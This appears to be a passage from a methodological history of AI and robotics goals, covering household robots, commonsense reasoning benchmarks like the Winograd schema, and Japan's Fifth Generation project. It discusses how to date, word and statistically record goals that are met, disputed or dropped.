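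Rossi and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Peter Stone, Michael Quinlan and Todd Hester to restrict the robots. Their speed, strength and precision would have to stay within a human-like range, they would have to differ somewhat from one another in ability, and they could communicate only by sounds that people can perceive. These limits make sense if the aim is to play football better than people do, but they are not part of the official goal. Anyone recording the goal has to say whether it includes the limits, because robots without them might win years earlier.

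The wording also doesn't specify whether the opponents are the men's or the women's champions, or what happens if the champions refuse to play. If they refuse, robots might be able to win but never get the chance. The 2016 milestones were hard to grade for the same reason, since a goal can be feasible without being achieved. A workable test would be a full-length match under FIFA rules against either reigning champion, with the restrictions on the robots agreed beforehand. If the champions refused, a win against another leading national team could count as strong evidence, but the entry would still be marked unclear.

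RoboCup's *Newsletter #2*, a plan for the humanoid league, predicts two classes of robots, one able to play with children of up to ten and one able to compete with teenagers and adults. A win over ten-year-olds would make headlines and look like success, but the goal should still be recorded as open. Nakagawa also worries that rules with a maximum size but no clear minimum reward small, agile robots, which may not be the right direction for a team that has to beat adults.

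### A household robot has no founding document

People have promised robots that do housework for at least as long as they have promised robot footballers, but nobody is in charge of the housework goal. It has no official wording or agreed test, so the historian has to choose a starting document, and the entry depends heavily on that choice.

One candidate is a 1964 forecast by the British engineer Meredith Thring. Writing about the home in a series of forecasts for 1984, he expected a robot to take over routine jobs such as scrubbing floors, washing up and making beds. The forecast gives the goal's wording, the date it was posed and a deadline, which passed without such a robot.

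In RoboCup@Home, a league that began in 2006, robots do chores and interact with people in a mock home. The tests combine speech, object recognition, navigation and grasping. Tasks have included following a person, putting away groceries and carrying out a spoken request that the team does not know in advance. The league is a poor source for a single goal because RoboCup reviews its rules every year and makes them harder as the teams improve, so no score would lead the organisers to declare the household robot finished. A historian can record individual tests from a particular year's rulebook, as long as each entry includes that year's wording.

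The third candidate is the coffee test. In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak gave making coffee in a stranger's house as an example of something that machines would not be able to do. Others turned this into a test for general AI, in which a robot enters an ordinary home it has never seen, finds the kitchen, coffee machine, coffee and a mug, and makes a cup. This is the clearest of the three candidates, but its starting date is that of a sceptic's remark, as in the flight and atomic-energy examples.

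### What home robots did in 2025

A home robot's results mean little unless readers know whether a person was controlling it remotely, whether it had seen the home before, how many attempts it made, and who counted them. Company demonstrations often leave out some of these facts.

1X, a robotics company, began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a humanoid home robot priced at 20,000 dollars. The company said that Neo would do some chores by itself and that a remote operator could guide it through those it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before its launch, an operator controlled it during all the chores she saw. Fetching a bottle of water took over a minute, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. These times reflect the abilities of the robot's body and its operator, so Neo's success rate without an operator should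 be recorded as "not measured" rather than zero.

Physical Intelligence, which develops robot software, made stronger claims. In April 2025 it showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. In November it reported that a later system succeeded at making espresso more than 90 percent of the time. The company ran and scored these trials itself. The espresso result is also further from Wozniak's coffee test than it sounds, because the robot had practised on the machine it used, and the hard part of the test is that everything in the kitchen is unfamiliar.

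A household robot that does ten chores a day and succeeds at each with a probability of 0.9 will complete all ten on only about 35 percent of days (0.9^10). To complete all ten on 90 percent of days, it would need to succeed at each chore about 99 percent of the time.

Independent measurements are rarer and lower. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by Stanford researchers, teams competed on 50 simulated household chores, with 200 human demonstrations of each to learn from. The winning team scored 26 percent, which included credit for partly finished chores, so the robots completed at most 26 percent of the chores and probably fewer. The simulator leaves out some real difficulties, such as worn motors, and adds others, such as imperfect physics, so the score does not directly predict performance in a real kitchen. But because the organisers set the chores and did the scoring, the result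 is a better guide to general housework than a company's results on its best chore.

Neither kind of evidence comes close to showing that Thring's goal has been met. The robots that many people own have much simpler bodies. Rossi and colleagues observe that the most successful robots in everyday surroundings have been those with reduced motor abilities, such as robot vacuum cleaners and toys.

### How the date and the wording change the entry

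The evidence on home robots above ends in 2025, so under the last-check rule we count the time for these goals only up to that year. The table shows four ways to record the goal people loosely call the household robot.

| Wording | Posed | Status | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over routine housework | 1964 | open | more than 61 years |
| Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | 2007 | open | more than 18 years |
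| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | unclear | more than 9 years, if open |
| Vacuum the floors | 1964, as part of the first goal | met in about 2002 | about 38 years |

If a goal has a constant 2 percent chance of being met each year, it has a 30 percent chance of still being open after 61 years and a 70 percent chance after 18. The 61-year wait is therefore much better evidence that housework is hard for robots. Entering both wordings of the goal in a pooled list would count nearly the same difficulty twice. A sensible rule is to keep the earliest dated wording, then redo the calculation with the later one to see how much the answer changes.

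Narrowing the goal has an even larger effect, because it can turn an open goal into a met one. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, went on sale in 2002 and does one of the jobs a domestic robot was supposed to do. Anyone who defines the goal as "a robot that cleans floors" would record it as met after 38 years. Narrowing it further, to one chore in one familiar room, lets developers succeed almost whenever they like, since they can choose the chore and rearrange the room. These are real achievements, but hardly anyone had set them as goals before a robot could do them.

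Companies have good reason to narrow the goal, because a robot that does one job well is easier to build and sell than one that does everything badly. The historian has to keep the goal as it was first stated. If Thring asked for a robot to take over the housework, his goal is still open after the arrival of a robot that only vacuums. The robot vacuum should be recorded as a separate goal only if an earlier document asked for one.

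## Recording goals whose completion is disputed: commonsense reasoning

Commonsense reasoning covers the everyday knowledge that nearly all adults share, such as that a big thing won't fit in a small box, and the ability to draw obvious conclusions from it. Well-informed people disagree about whether machines already have it, which makes it harder to record than the goal of having robots do the housework. Nobody seriously claims that robots have met that goal, so a historian can record it as open and argue only about its starting date.

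### From the advice taker to the Winograd schema

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, set the goal of commonsense reasoning in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959). He described an "advice taker", a program that people would instruct by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. He defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a "sufficiently wide" class of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport and has to conclude that he should walk to his car and drive there.

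McCarthy presented the paper in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, so the starting date could be either 1958 or 1959. The calculations below use 1959, and one year makes little difference to a wait of more than six decades. The wording of the goal is a bigger problem, because McCarthy defined the goal without explaining how wide a class of conclusions is wide enough, so there is no test for whether it has been met.

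In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the best-known attempt to give a program common sense by writing the knowledge down. His team entered everyday facts and rules by hand, in a form of logic, hoping that a program with enough of them could learn the rest by reading. Cyc grew to millions of these statements and found some commercial uses, but the field never accepted that it had common sense. A historian who used "write down a million everyday facts" as the test would have recorded the goal as met. Cyc was one attempt at McCarthy's goal, so it needs no entry of its own, and its years are part of the wait since 1959.

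In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test that a program could clearly pass or fail, and he published it in 2011. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, presented it as an alternative to Turing's imitation game. The test is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is:

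- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. The examiner picks one of the two sentences at random and asks what is too large or too small. A program that always chooses the nearer noun will be right half the time, because the words the sentences share suggest the same answer in both. Only the changed word can help, and a person uses it by knowing how objects fit into containers.

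The rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, they excluded "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, and people get about 95 percent.

### From 58 percent to 90 percent in three years

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the software company Nuance offered 25,000 dollars to a program that scored at least 90 percent in two rounds and came within 5 points of human performance. Round one had 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published books and articles, and round two would have used Winograd schemas. Four teams entered six systems. The best two scored 58 percent after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the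 input files, and the others scored between 32 and 48 percent. No system qualified for round two, so the contest never used an actual schema. The organisers offered the contest again in 2018, but Nuance later withdrew its sponsorship and the prize, according to the challenge's website, Commonsense Reasoning.

Language models then improved very quickly, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) document in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. In 2018, systems based on Google's language model BERT did no better on one version of the test than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019 a system scored 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and in November another scored 90.1 percent. Both started from models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which developers then trained further on pronoun problems.

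The November score just reaches the contest's threshold. Winning the contest would have been harder, because its problems were unpublished and the 273 sentences were public. Even so, Kocijan and colleagues accept that AI systems have largely overcome the challenge as originally formulated.

### Why passing did not settle the matter

Kocijan and colleagues argue that the systems passed without showing common sense. Their view deserves some weight because three of them helped develop the challenge, and Kocijan, who built the May 2019 system, had more reason than most to think highly of the result.

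Part of their case is that the test has faults. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. This explains little of the score, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average only 57 percent. More seriously, the models' training text may have included the answers, or something close to them, and training on pronoun problems may teach tricks that work only on pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Yanai Elazar's group in which scores fell significantly after it corrected for these problems and tightened the scoring. They acknowledge that these experiments, which covered systems with special training on the task, don't apply to later models without it.

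The test also covers common sense incompletely. Only one schema in the collection involves reasoning about what one person believes about another's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming. The designers now say it was also a mistake to assume that because people use common sense to work out what pronouns refer to, machines would have to.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined whether scores on such tests predict performance on other tasks. They gave 23 models eight tasks that need unstated knowledge and four well-known commonsense benchmarks, including WinoGrande, a much larger set of Winograd-style problems. After allowing for model size and general ability, the benchmark scores consistently predicted results on only a few of the tasks, such as questions about people's false beliefs, and poorly predicted whether a model understood sarcasm. HellaSwag,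 one of the four benchmarks, has a worse problem, because models often choose the same ending to a story even when researchers replace the beginning with irrelevant text, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). Gevers and Daelemans used models with at most 72 billion parameters, all older than the leading systems of 2026, so their study is better evidence about the tests than about today's AI.

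A score of 90 percent in 2019 was weak evidence of common sense, but that doesn't show that later systems lack it.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

A popular question in early 2026 resembled McCarthy's airport problem. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială* reports that 42 of 53 models recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Two of the 11 that recommended driving did so because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

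*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) introduces 100 questions in this style, such as whether to google for help when the internet is down. The best of eight models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, answered 80.3 percent correctly, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 39.7 percent correctly. Tang assumes that people would find the questions trivial but had no formal human baseline.

The scores of people and AI models are closest on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes as a test of common sense. Nine people, each answering 25 questions, averaged 83.7 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 81.9 percent. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's summary whose figures are labelled "unverified",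 lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6 percent by 8 September 2026. Chance alone could move the human average, which is based on 225 answers, by about 5 points either way, so the best models and the people are roughly level.

Models do much worse when the questions involve pictures. In October 2026, the research group Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian published a test with 288 still scenes and 234 video clips. Its questions include whether a car will fit between two parked ones and who in a room holds unspoken authority. People scored 93.1 percent, GPT-6 Astra 53.6 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6 percent, according to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report. The researchers traced 94 percent of the errors to what the models failed to see and 5 percent to faulty logic.

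In a kitchen test from December 2025, models looked at a photograph and guessed which drawer or cupboard held an item. ZDNet Korea's *AI에게 접시 가져다달라 했더니 냉장고부터 연 이유* reports that GPT-4o was right 8 percent of the time, against 6 percent for random guessing. Three people scored only 27, 36 and 38 percent, because households store things differently. The researchers then scored 23 percent with a system that described each cupboard in words and passed the descriptions to a language model.

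| Test | People | Best AI result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas, 2019 | about 95% | 90.1% |
| Kitchen storage, December 2025 | 27–38% | 23% |
| BrainBench, March 2026 | no formal baseline | 80.3% |
| SimpleBench, September 2026 | 83.7% | 86.6%, unverified |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, October 2026 | 93.1% | 53.6% |

Critics see results like these as evidence that models lack something basic. Tang concludes that models give the answer that usually fits similar-sounding questions and fail to apply knowledge they have. Scale Labs concludes that better reasoning cannot make up for weak vision.

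ZDNet Korea reads the kitchen result more favourably, as a sign that AI is starting to match people's everyday sense, though the system was statistically level only with the lowest-scoring of the three people. McCarthy's definition offers a better case for counting the goal as met. He asked for a program that draws conclusions from what people tell it, and on written questions the best models now do about as well as a small group of ordinary adults, who got a sixth of the questions wrong.

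The case is stronger because test designers look for questions that machines fail. Tang drew his categories partly from collections of AI mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues selected easy questions partly for "shock value", meaning how surprising it is when a leading model gets them wrong. Scores on these tests don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Human vision would also look poor on a test made up of optical illusions.

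Even on those questions, the top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. On average, they answered all four questions in a related group correctly only 85.8 percent of the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Occasional random slips would produce about the same drop, since a model that is right 98 percent of the time would get four questions in a row right 92 percent of the time (0.98^4), and one that is right 96 percent of the time would do so 85 percent of the time.

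On this evidence, a judge could fairly call the goal met if they take common sense to mean reasoning about what one reads, but should call it open if they think common sense includes understanding what one sees.

### Three codings of the same goal

A historian can enter McCarthy's goal in three ways.

**Met when a named test was passed.** If the Winograd schema challenge is the test, someone met the goal in 2019, after 60 years.

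If no existing test captures the goal and current systems still fall short of it, the entry is recorded as still open and censored at 67 years, counting from 1959 to 2026.

A historian may be confident that present systems have common sense but not know what year they acquired it. The earliest plausible date is 2019, because programs were still close to guessing in 2018, and the latest is 2026. The waiting time is therefore between 60 and 67 years. Statisticians call such an entry interval-censored.

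To estimate a rate of success from these entries, the historian calculates how probable each entry would be at a given rate. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of that rate, and the rate with the highest likelihood fits the record best. Each goal's probability is called its likelihood contribution.

The contributions come from the survival curve, S, which gives the share of goals still unmet after each number of years. Call the earliest plausible waiting time *L* and the latest *R*. The share of goals still open after *L* years is S(*L*). Some of those will remain open after *R* years, and their share is S(*R*). Subtracting leaves the goals that people met between the two dates, so the contribution is

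S(*L*) − S(*R*).

Suppose each open goal has a 2 percent chance of being met each year. The chance that a goal is still open after 60 years is then S(60) = e^(−1.2) = 0.301, and after 67 years it is S(67) = e^(−1.34) = 0.262. The contribution is the difference, 0.039. Out of a hundred such goals, people would meet about four between years 60 and 67.

The table compares the three codings at two other rates. A goal met at a known time contributes the rate multiplied by the share of goals still open at that time.

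| Coding | Contribution | At 1% a year | At 5% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met in 2019 | rate × S(60) | 0.0055 | 0.0025 | 2.2 |
| Met between 2019 and 2026 | S(60) − S(67) | 0.037 | 0.015 | 2.5 |
| Still open in 2026 | S(67) | 0.512 | 0.035 | 14.6 |

The size of a contribution means little by itself, because the three codings describe different events. The ratio shows how strongly an entry favours a rate of 1 percent over a rate of 5 percent. It is almost the same for a goal met in 2019 and a goal met at some unknown time since, so whether the goal has been met matters far more than the year. A later section calculates how much recoding one goal changes an estimate.

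A common mistake is to use the interval formula, which assumes success by *R*, for a goal that may not have been met. Someone who is confident only that the goal was open until 2019 has no latest date for its completion. As *R* grows without limit, S(*R*) falls to zero (if every goal is eventually met), and the contribution becomes S(60), the same as if the goal were recorded as censored at 60 years.

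### Declaring success too early, and moving the goal

Treating a goal as met when machines pass a test that does not capture it makes the wait look too short. The Winograd challenge is a good example because its designers thought carefully about it but still picked a task that machines could learn without most of the commonsense reasoning the designers wanted.

The opposite error is to redefine a goal once a machine succeeds, which makes the wait look longer than it was, or endless. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on AI timelines, defends some redefinition, arguing that people learn what a goal left out only by reaching it. For example, early researchers assumed that a chess program would have to think, but chess programs succeeded by searching through moves.

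Deciding after a goal is met that it didn't require intelligence can be a real discovery, but it also lets people misremember what they used to believe. Kocijan and colleagues write that people did not think chess was essential to building an intelligent machine. But Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Whichever view was more common, the chess entry doesn't change, because Simon forecast only that a computer would become world champion.

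One way to tell a fair objection from a moved goal is to check when it was first made. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis by email in February 2011 that researchers would find clever techniques for solving Winograd schemas without solving the problem of understanding. In 2012 another researcher asked the designers whether a system that passed would really convince them of its intelligence. Both objections came at least seven years before any system passed, so refusing to treat passing the challenge as proof of common sense does not move the goal. Someone who wants to require an understanding of video would likewise need to find a document from before 2019 that includes this requirement.

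Replacing tests as soon as systems pass them has a similar effect. WinoGrande introduced a new test because systems had come close to human scores on the original schemas without, it argued, having common sense. Replacing a test for that reason is good scientific practice, but if "common sense" always means the newest test that machines fail, the goal will stay open by definition, and the time recorded for it will reflect how inventive test designers are.

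### Why the Winograd test has its own entry

The Winograd challenge and McCarthy's goal differ in starting date, wording and outcome. Levesque published the challenge in 2011 with its own scoring method, and a system reached 90 percent in 2019. It is recorded as met after eight years, or nine if the historian counts from 2010. McCarthy's goal keeps its 1959 starting date and whichever of the three codings the historian prefers.

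Combining McCarthy's goal and the 2011 challenge into one entry would describe neither accurately. "Posed in 1959, met in 2019" would judge McCarthy's much broader goal by the 2011 test. "Posed in 2011, still open" would give McCarthy's unmet goal the challenge's start date, which leaves out 52 years of waiting.

The earlier advice against entering two wordings of the housework goal does not apply here. Those wordings described nearly the same task, whereas a program can work out what pronouns refer to and still advise someone to go to the car wash without a car. The two entries aren't fully independent, though, because the same advances in language models affect both.

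Listing benchmarks separately can also produce too many entries. Davis maintains a collection that already contained 157 commonsense benchmarks when Kocijan and colleagues wrote. Models now come close to human scores on most of the older ones, so giving each benchmark its own entry would fill the list with short waits and obscure the single long wait, for commonsense reasoning itself, that prompted people to write them. Taking goals only from lists chosen in advance guards against this.

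## Recording goals that were dropped: Japan's Fifth Generation project

Researchers are still working on common sense in AI, but other goals stay unmet because the people who set them stop trying, often without announcing it. A historian has to notice when this happens and decide how to record it.

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project is a good example because its planners set numerical targets and outsiders described its progress at several points. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched it in April 1982 as a ten-year programme and later extended it by a year. It cost 54.15 billion yen (about 417 million dollars) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). A new research institute, ICOT, did the central work under its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi.

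### What the planners promised

Engineers distinguished earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips. The fifth generation would differ in how it worked, running many processors at once and drawing conclusions from stored facts and rules. For example, given the rule that every bird has feathers and the fact that a penguin is a bird, it would conclude that a penguin has feathers. Applying one rule in this way is called a logical inference.

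The planners wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences a second. These figures come from an official overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of the planners, excerpted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). The institute's first machine, which began running in December 1983, made about 30,000 a second, so the target was at least 3,000 times faster.

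The computers' speed was meant to make new uses possible. JIPDEC, a government-backed computing centre, published its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) before the project's launch. The report lists 26 research themes, starting with machine translation, question answering, speech understanding, image understanding and problem solving. The planners expected people to talk to these computers in everyday language, and the computers to learn and make inferences much as people do. They planned to complete prototypes in 1990.

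The project's planners also had political reasons. Japan had an ageing population and few natural resources, and they wanted the country to lead in computing instead of following others.

### Checking the language targets

People who write about the project often repeat three figures: a 100,000-word translation vocabulary, 90 percent translation accuracy, and 95 percent speech recognition accuracy. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, a 1984 review by Gaines, is the best source for checking them. It covers the Japanese plan theme by theme and gives a page reference for each target.

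The Fifth Generation plan called for a general-purpose translation system covering several languages, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. It would translate with 90 percent accuracy and leave the remaining 10 percent to human translators, at no more than 30 percent of the cost of human translation.

Gaines reports that the speech target was a "phonetic typewriter", a machine that takes dictation, with a vocabulary growing from a few hundred words to 10,000. He gives no accuracy figure. The 95 percent figure appears in popular accounts from the time and may come from another planning document, but a historian should leave it out of the entry until someone finds that document.

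The plan had other measurable targets. A question-answering system would use 2,000 Japanese words and 1,000 inference rules after five years, and later 5,000 words and 10,000 rules. A program for the board game Go would reach "amateur grade 1", roughly the level of a strong club player.

Gaines considered several of these targets undemanding. He had good reason in the case of speech, because Japanese researchers had already reported 93 percent recognition for ten speakers with a vocabulary of nearly 2,000 words. He also thought the translation target was not too demanding, at least for technical text. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading translation researcher, had written in the 1960s that fully automatic translation would never come close to the quality of a qualified human translator. Gaines called the problem a major hurdle but not an impassable barrier. He was right, but overcoming it took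 more than thirty years.

### Why the verdicts of 1992 disagree

In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Watkins reproduces the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Fuchi said that people had called the project reckless ten years earlier, and now criticised it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". He may have been admitting failure or only describing what the critics said.

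Foreign computer scientists who evaluated the project that summer were much more positive. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel 1992), a German evaluation dated the day before the *Times* story, calls the project an outstanding success, mainly because the institute had designed hardware and software together using logic and had gained a great deal of speed from parallel processing.

The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro reread the goals he had attributed to the project ten years earlier. One was to develop integrated systems suited to the main computer applications of the next decade, and the other was to raise Japan's prestige by doing original research and sharing it. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, considers both "fully achieved". The project was based on logic programming, in which programs are written as facts and rules. Shapiro had also hoped that the project would prove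 this method superior and that commercial applications would be well under way, but neither had happened.

In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, two Swedish evaluators, Haridi and Sundström, list three goals: tools for processing knowledge, highly parallel computers, and a programming language to connect the two. They call these goals very ambitious at the time but say they "seem achievable" given what people knew by the end of the project, which is a weaker claim than that the project had achieved them. They also argue that a project with a fixed deadline and borrowed staff could not do its best for both science and industry.

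The evaluators and the newspaper judged the project against different goals. The goals that Shapiro and the Swedish evaluators list include no specific AI capability, such as translating, taking dictation or playing Go, whereas the *Times* compared the results with the promise of machines that think. A project can build a parallel computer and a programming language for it without building a machine that understands speech.

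The people who judged the project also had interests of their own. Bibel openly describes his long connection with it. He had shared Fuchi's vision of logic as the basis of computing since 1979, lectured at the project's first conference and spent two weeks at the institute in 1990. Shapiro had designed one of the languages that the institute studied before it created its own. The newspaper published its story during an American debate about whether the government should help industry, and presented the project as a warning that Japan's ministry could choose the wrong technology.

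John McCarthy had visited much earlier. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, 1984), he writes that he considered common sense one of the project's goals, asked who was working on it, and was told "no-one". He expected the institute to build parallel machines successfully, because that was straightforward engineering. He doubted that it would achieve the wider goals, because these needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule, and most of the staff were engineers on three-year loans from companies.

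The answer McCarthy got was true only at the time of his visit. Furukawa's overview mentions later research on non-monotonic reasoning, in which one may have to withdraw a conclusion after learning more. McCarthy had studied this part of common sense. Still, his forecast was better than either of the simple verdicts of 1992, because he separated the parts of the project before judging them.

### One project, several goals

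If a historian records the project as a single goal, the result depends on whether they trust the newspaper or the evaluators. Recording each of the planners' goals separately avoids this. The table counts waits from 1981, when the planners presented the project. The grades and dates since 1992 are a rough reading.

| Goal in the plan | During the project | Later | Wait from 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
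| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | met at the lower end, about 1992 | | about 11 years |
| Translation at 90% accuracy, 100,000 words | dropped by 1987 | met by others, 2016–2023 | 35–42 years |
| Taking dictation, 10,000 words | no longer a main goal by 1989 | met by others, 1990–1997 | 9–16 years |
| General question answering | not met | met by others, about 2022 | about 41 years |
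| Go at amateur grade 1 | not met | met by others, about 2009 | about 28 years |
| Intelligence approaching a person's | no test | unclear | |

Furukawa forecast that by about 2000 a circuit board would make 20 million inferences a second, a hundred times more than a board in the project's parallel machine. Each of the project's boards held one processor, so a processor made about 200,000 inferences a second. A thousand of them could make at most 200 million, which is near the bottom of the target range. Furukawa expected a single large machine to reach one billion by about 2000. Inference speed is the clearest success in the table, but it is a hardware target, so the rule of including only AI capabilities excludes it from a list of AI goals.

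**Translation.** The institute's researchers wanted to store dictionaries and grammar rules in a knowledge base and have the machine translate by reasoning from them. Later developers succeeded with a different method. Sumita, in *Speech Translation Technology in MASTAR Project*, attributes much of the progress in speech and language processing to collecting large amounts of text and speech and training machine-learning systems on them. By a lenient standard, the target was met in 2016, when neural networks greatly improved translation between Japanese and English. A stricter standard might put the date at about 2023, when large language models could also use the context of a whole document.

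By 1990 one could buy a dictation program that recognised tens of thousands of words if the speaker paused between them, and by 1997 such programs accepted continuous speech. They matched sounds and word sequences using statistics from recordings and text, whereas the Japanese planners had expected the machine to correct its errors by analysing the meaning of what was said.

Large language models now answer questions on almost any subject. They have no list of inference rules, so nobody can check whether they have reached the 10,000 in the project's question-answering target. The rule count described the method the planners expected to use, so a historian should record the capability instead.

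Go programs reached the level of a strong club player around 2009 by playing out thousands of partly random games from the current position and choosing the move that won most often.

Four of the project's goals for AI capabilities have a usable test. None had been met when the project ended, but all four had been met by 2026. They should be recorded as met, though this is weak evidence about AI goals in general, because the planners chose targets that they thought they could reach in ten years, and their most ambitious aim, intelligence approaching a person's, has no test and so cannot count as a failure.

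The wait also starts when the goal was first proposed rather than when the project began. The American mathematician Warren Weaver proposed machine translation in 1949. If a historian treats the Japanese target as a later wording of that goal, the wait is 67 to 74 years instead of 35 to 42.

### Ending a programme and giving up a goal

The entry needs one line for whether the goal is met or open, and a separate line for whether people are still working on it or have dropped it. The goal stays open until someone meets it, even if the project that set it has closed.

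In September 1987, Fuchi told a machine translation conference that the project "does not directly include machine translation" (Fuchi 1987, *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*). He still thought the project would supply useful components, and language processing remained one of its research themes, but the institute was no longer responsible for reaching the target of 90 percent accuracy for translation.

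Other people in Japan were already working on machine translation. The government had begun a separate translation project in April 1982, the same month as the Fifth Generation project (Nagao 1984). It lasted four years and produced a system for translating the abstracts of scientific papers. Nagao (1989) considers that the project showed the system could be practical, and reports that several companies then released commercial translation systems. These do not meet the 1981 target of a general-purpose system, but they show that people were still pursuing the goal.

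MITI had not given up on translation either. Funaki (1993) reports that development of a ministry-funded system for Chinese, Indonesian, Malaysian, Thai and Japanese began in 1987, the year of Fuchi's statement. The institute's idea for a large electronic dictionary had also become an independent national project. A historian who looked only at the Fifth Generation project would have recorded the goal as dropped while the ministry was still funding work on it.

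In a similar case in 1966, a committee known as ALPAC advised the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding for machine translation ended. JEIDA (1989), a Japanese electronics industry association, reassessed ALPAC's report and concluded that, read as a forecast, it was wrong about both the demand for translation and the progress of the technology. The association's members had an interest in selling translation systems, but later events support its conclusion.

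A programme can also end because it has succeeded, so the end of its funding does not by itself show that it failed. In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, then called ARPA, set the goal of understanding connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10 percent error. The five projects it funded ended in 1976, and Gaines reports that they comfortably achieved the objectives.

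A goal is less likely to be met while nobody is working on it. The entry should list the years in which someone is known to have worked on the goal, so that the calculation can include or exclude the idle years. A later section explains how to do this.

### Signs that someone has dropped a goal quietly

Few managers announce that they have given up on a goal, so a historian usually has to infer it from several kinds of evidence.

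Total funding can be a misleading guide to whether a goal was dropped. Kahaner's figures work out at about 2.7 billion yen a year in the project's first stage, 5.5 billion in the second and 7 billion from 1989 to 1991, so spending rose while the language goals were disappearing. The historian needs to know what each goal received, or at least what the next round of money was for. In this case, a two-year follow-on project that began in April 1993 was for making the institute's parallel software run on ordinary computers, not for renewing work on translation or dictation. ICOT published a newsletter about the follow-on project until June 1995.

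Benchmarks may disappear or change. In 1981 the planners measured translation by accuracy, vocabulary and cost. Fuchi's 1987 paper gives none of these figures and instead reports how quickly two programs could work out the grammar of three English sentences. The newer program took 0.8 to 1.8 seconds and the older one 23 to 113. This was real progress, but on a different measure. A goal may still be close when its benchmark is withdrawn. Soon after Nuance withdrew its prize for solving Winograd schemas, a language model reached the winning score.

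A project's aims may become narrower each time someone states them. In October 1989 the institute's researchers showed their machine to American scientists near Chicago. The machine did not talk, and Fuchi said the main goal was now parallel processing and the programming that went with it, not language comprehension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut*. JIPDEC's list of themes had started with translation, but Furukawa's overview, written after the project ended, lists the goals as a set of hardware and software technologies and a fast prototype. Anyone who read only the later description would not know that translation had been a target.

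**Staff** are sometimes the quickest evidence. McCarthy needed only one question to find out that a goal on paper had nobody working on it.

These signs can also give false alarms. At the 1989 demonstration, the editor of a newsletter on Japanese technology complained that the project had gone from 1,000 processors to 64. But the planners had always scheduled the full prototype for the last stage, which had only just begun, and one of the American hosts thought the work was "pretty much on track". A historian should compare progress with the schedule before recording a target as lowered. The planners had also said from the start that they would reassess the work as technology changed, so a change of direction was not necessarily an attempt to hide a failure.

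The American response to the Japanese project changed in a similar way. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme, which cost about a billion dollars over ten years and aimed, among other things, to build a military vehicle that could navigate on its own. A test vehicle followed roads in Colorado in the mid-1980s, but DARPA cut back its AI work later in the decade and moved towards high-performance computing. It ended the programme in 1993 without producing a vehicle the army could use.

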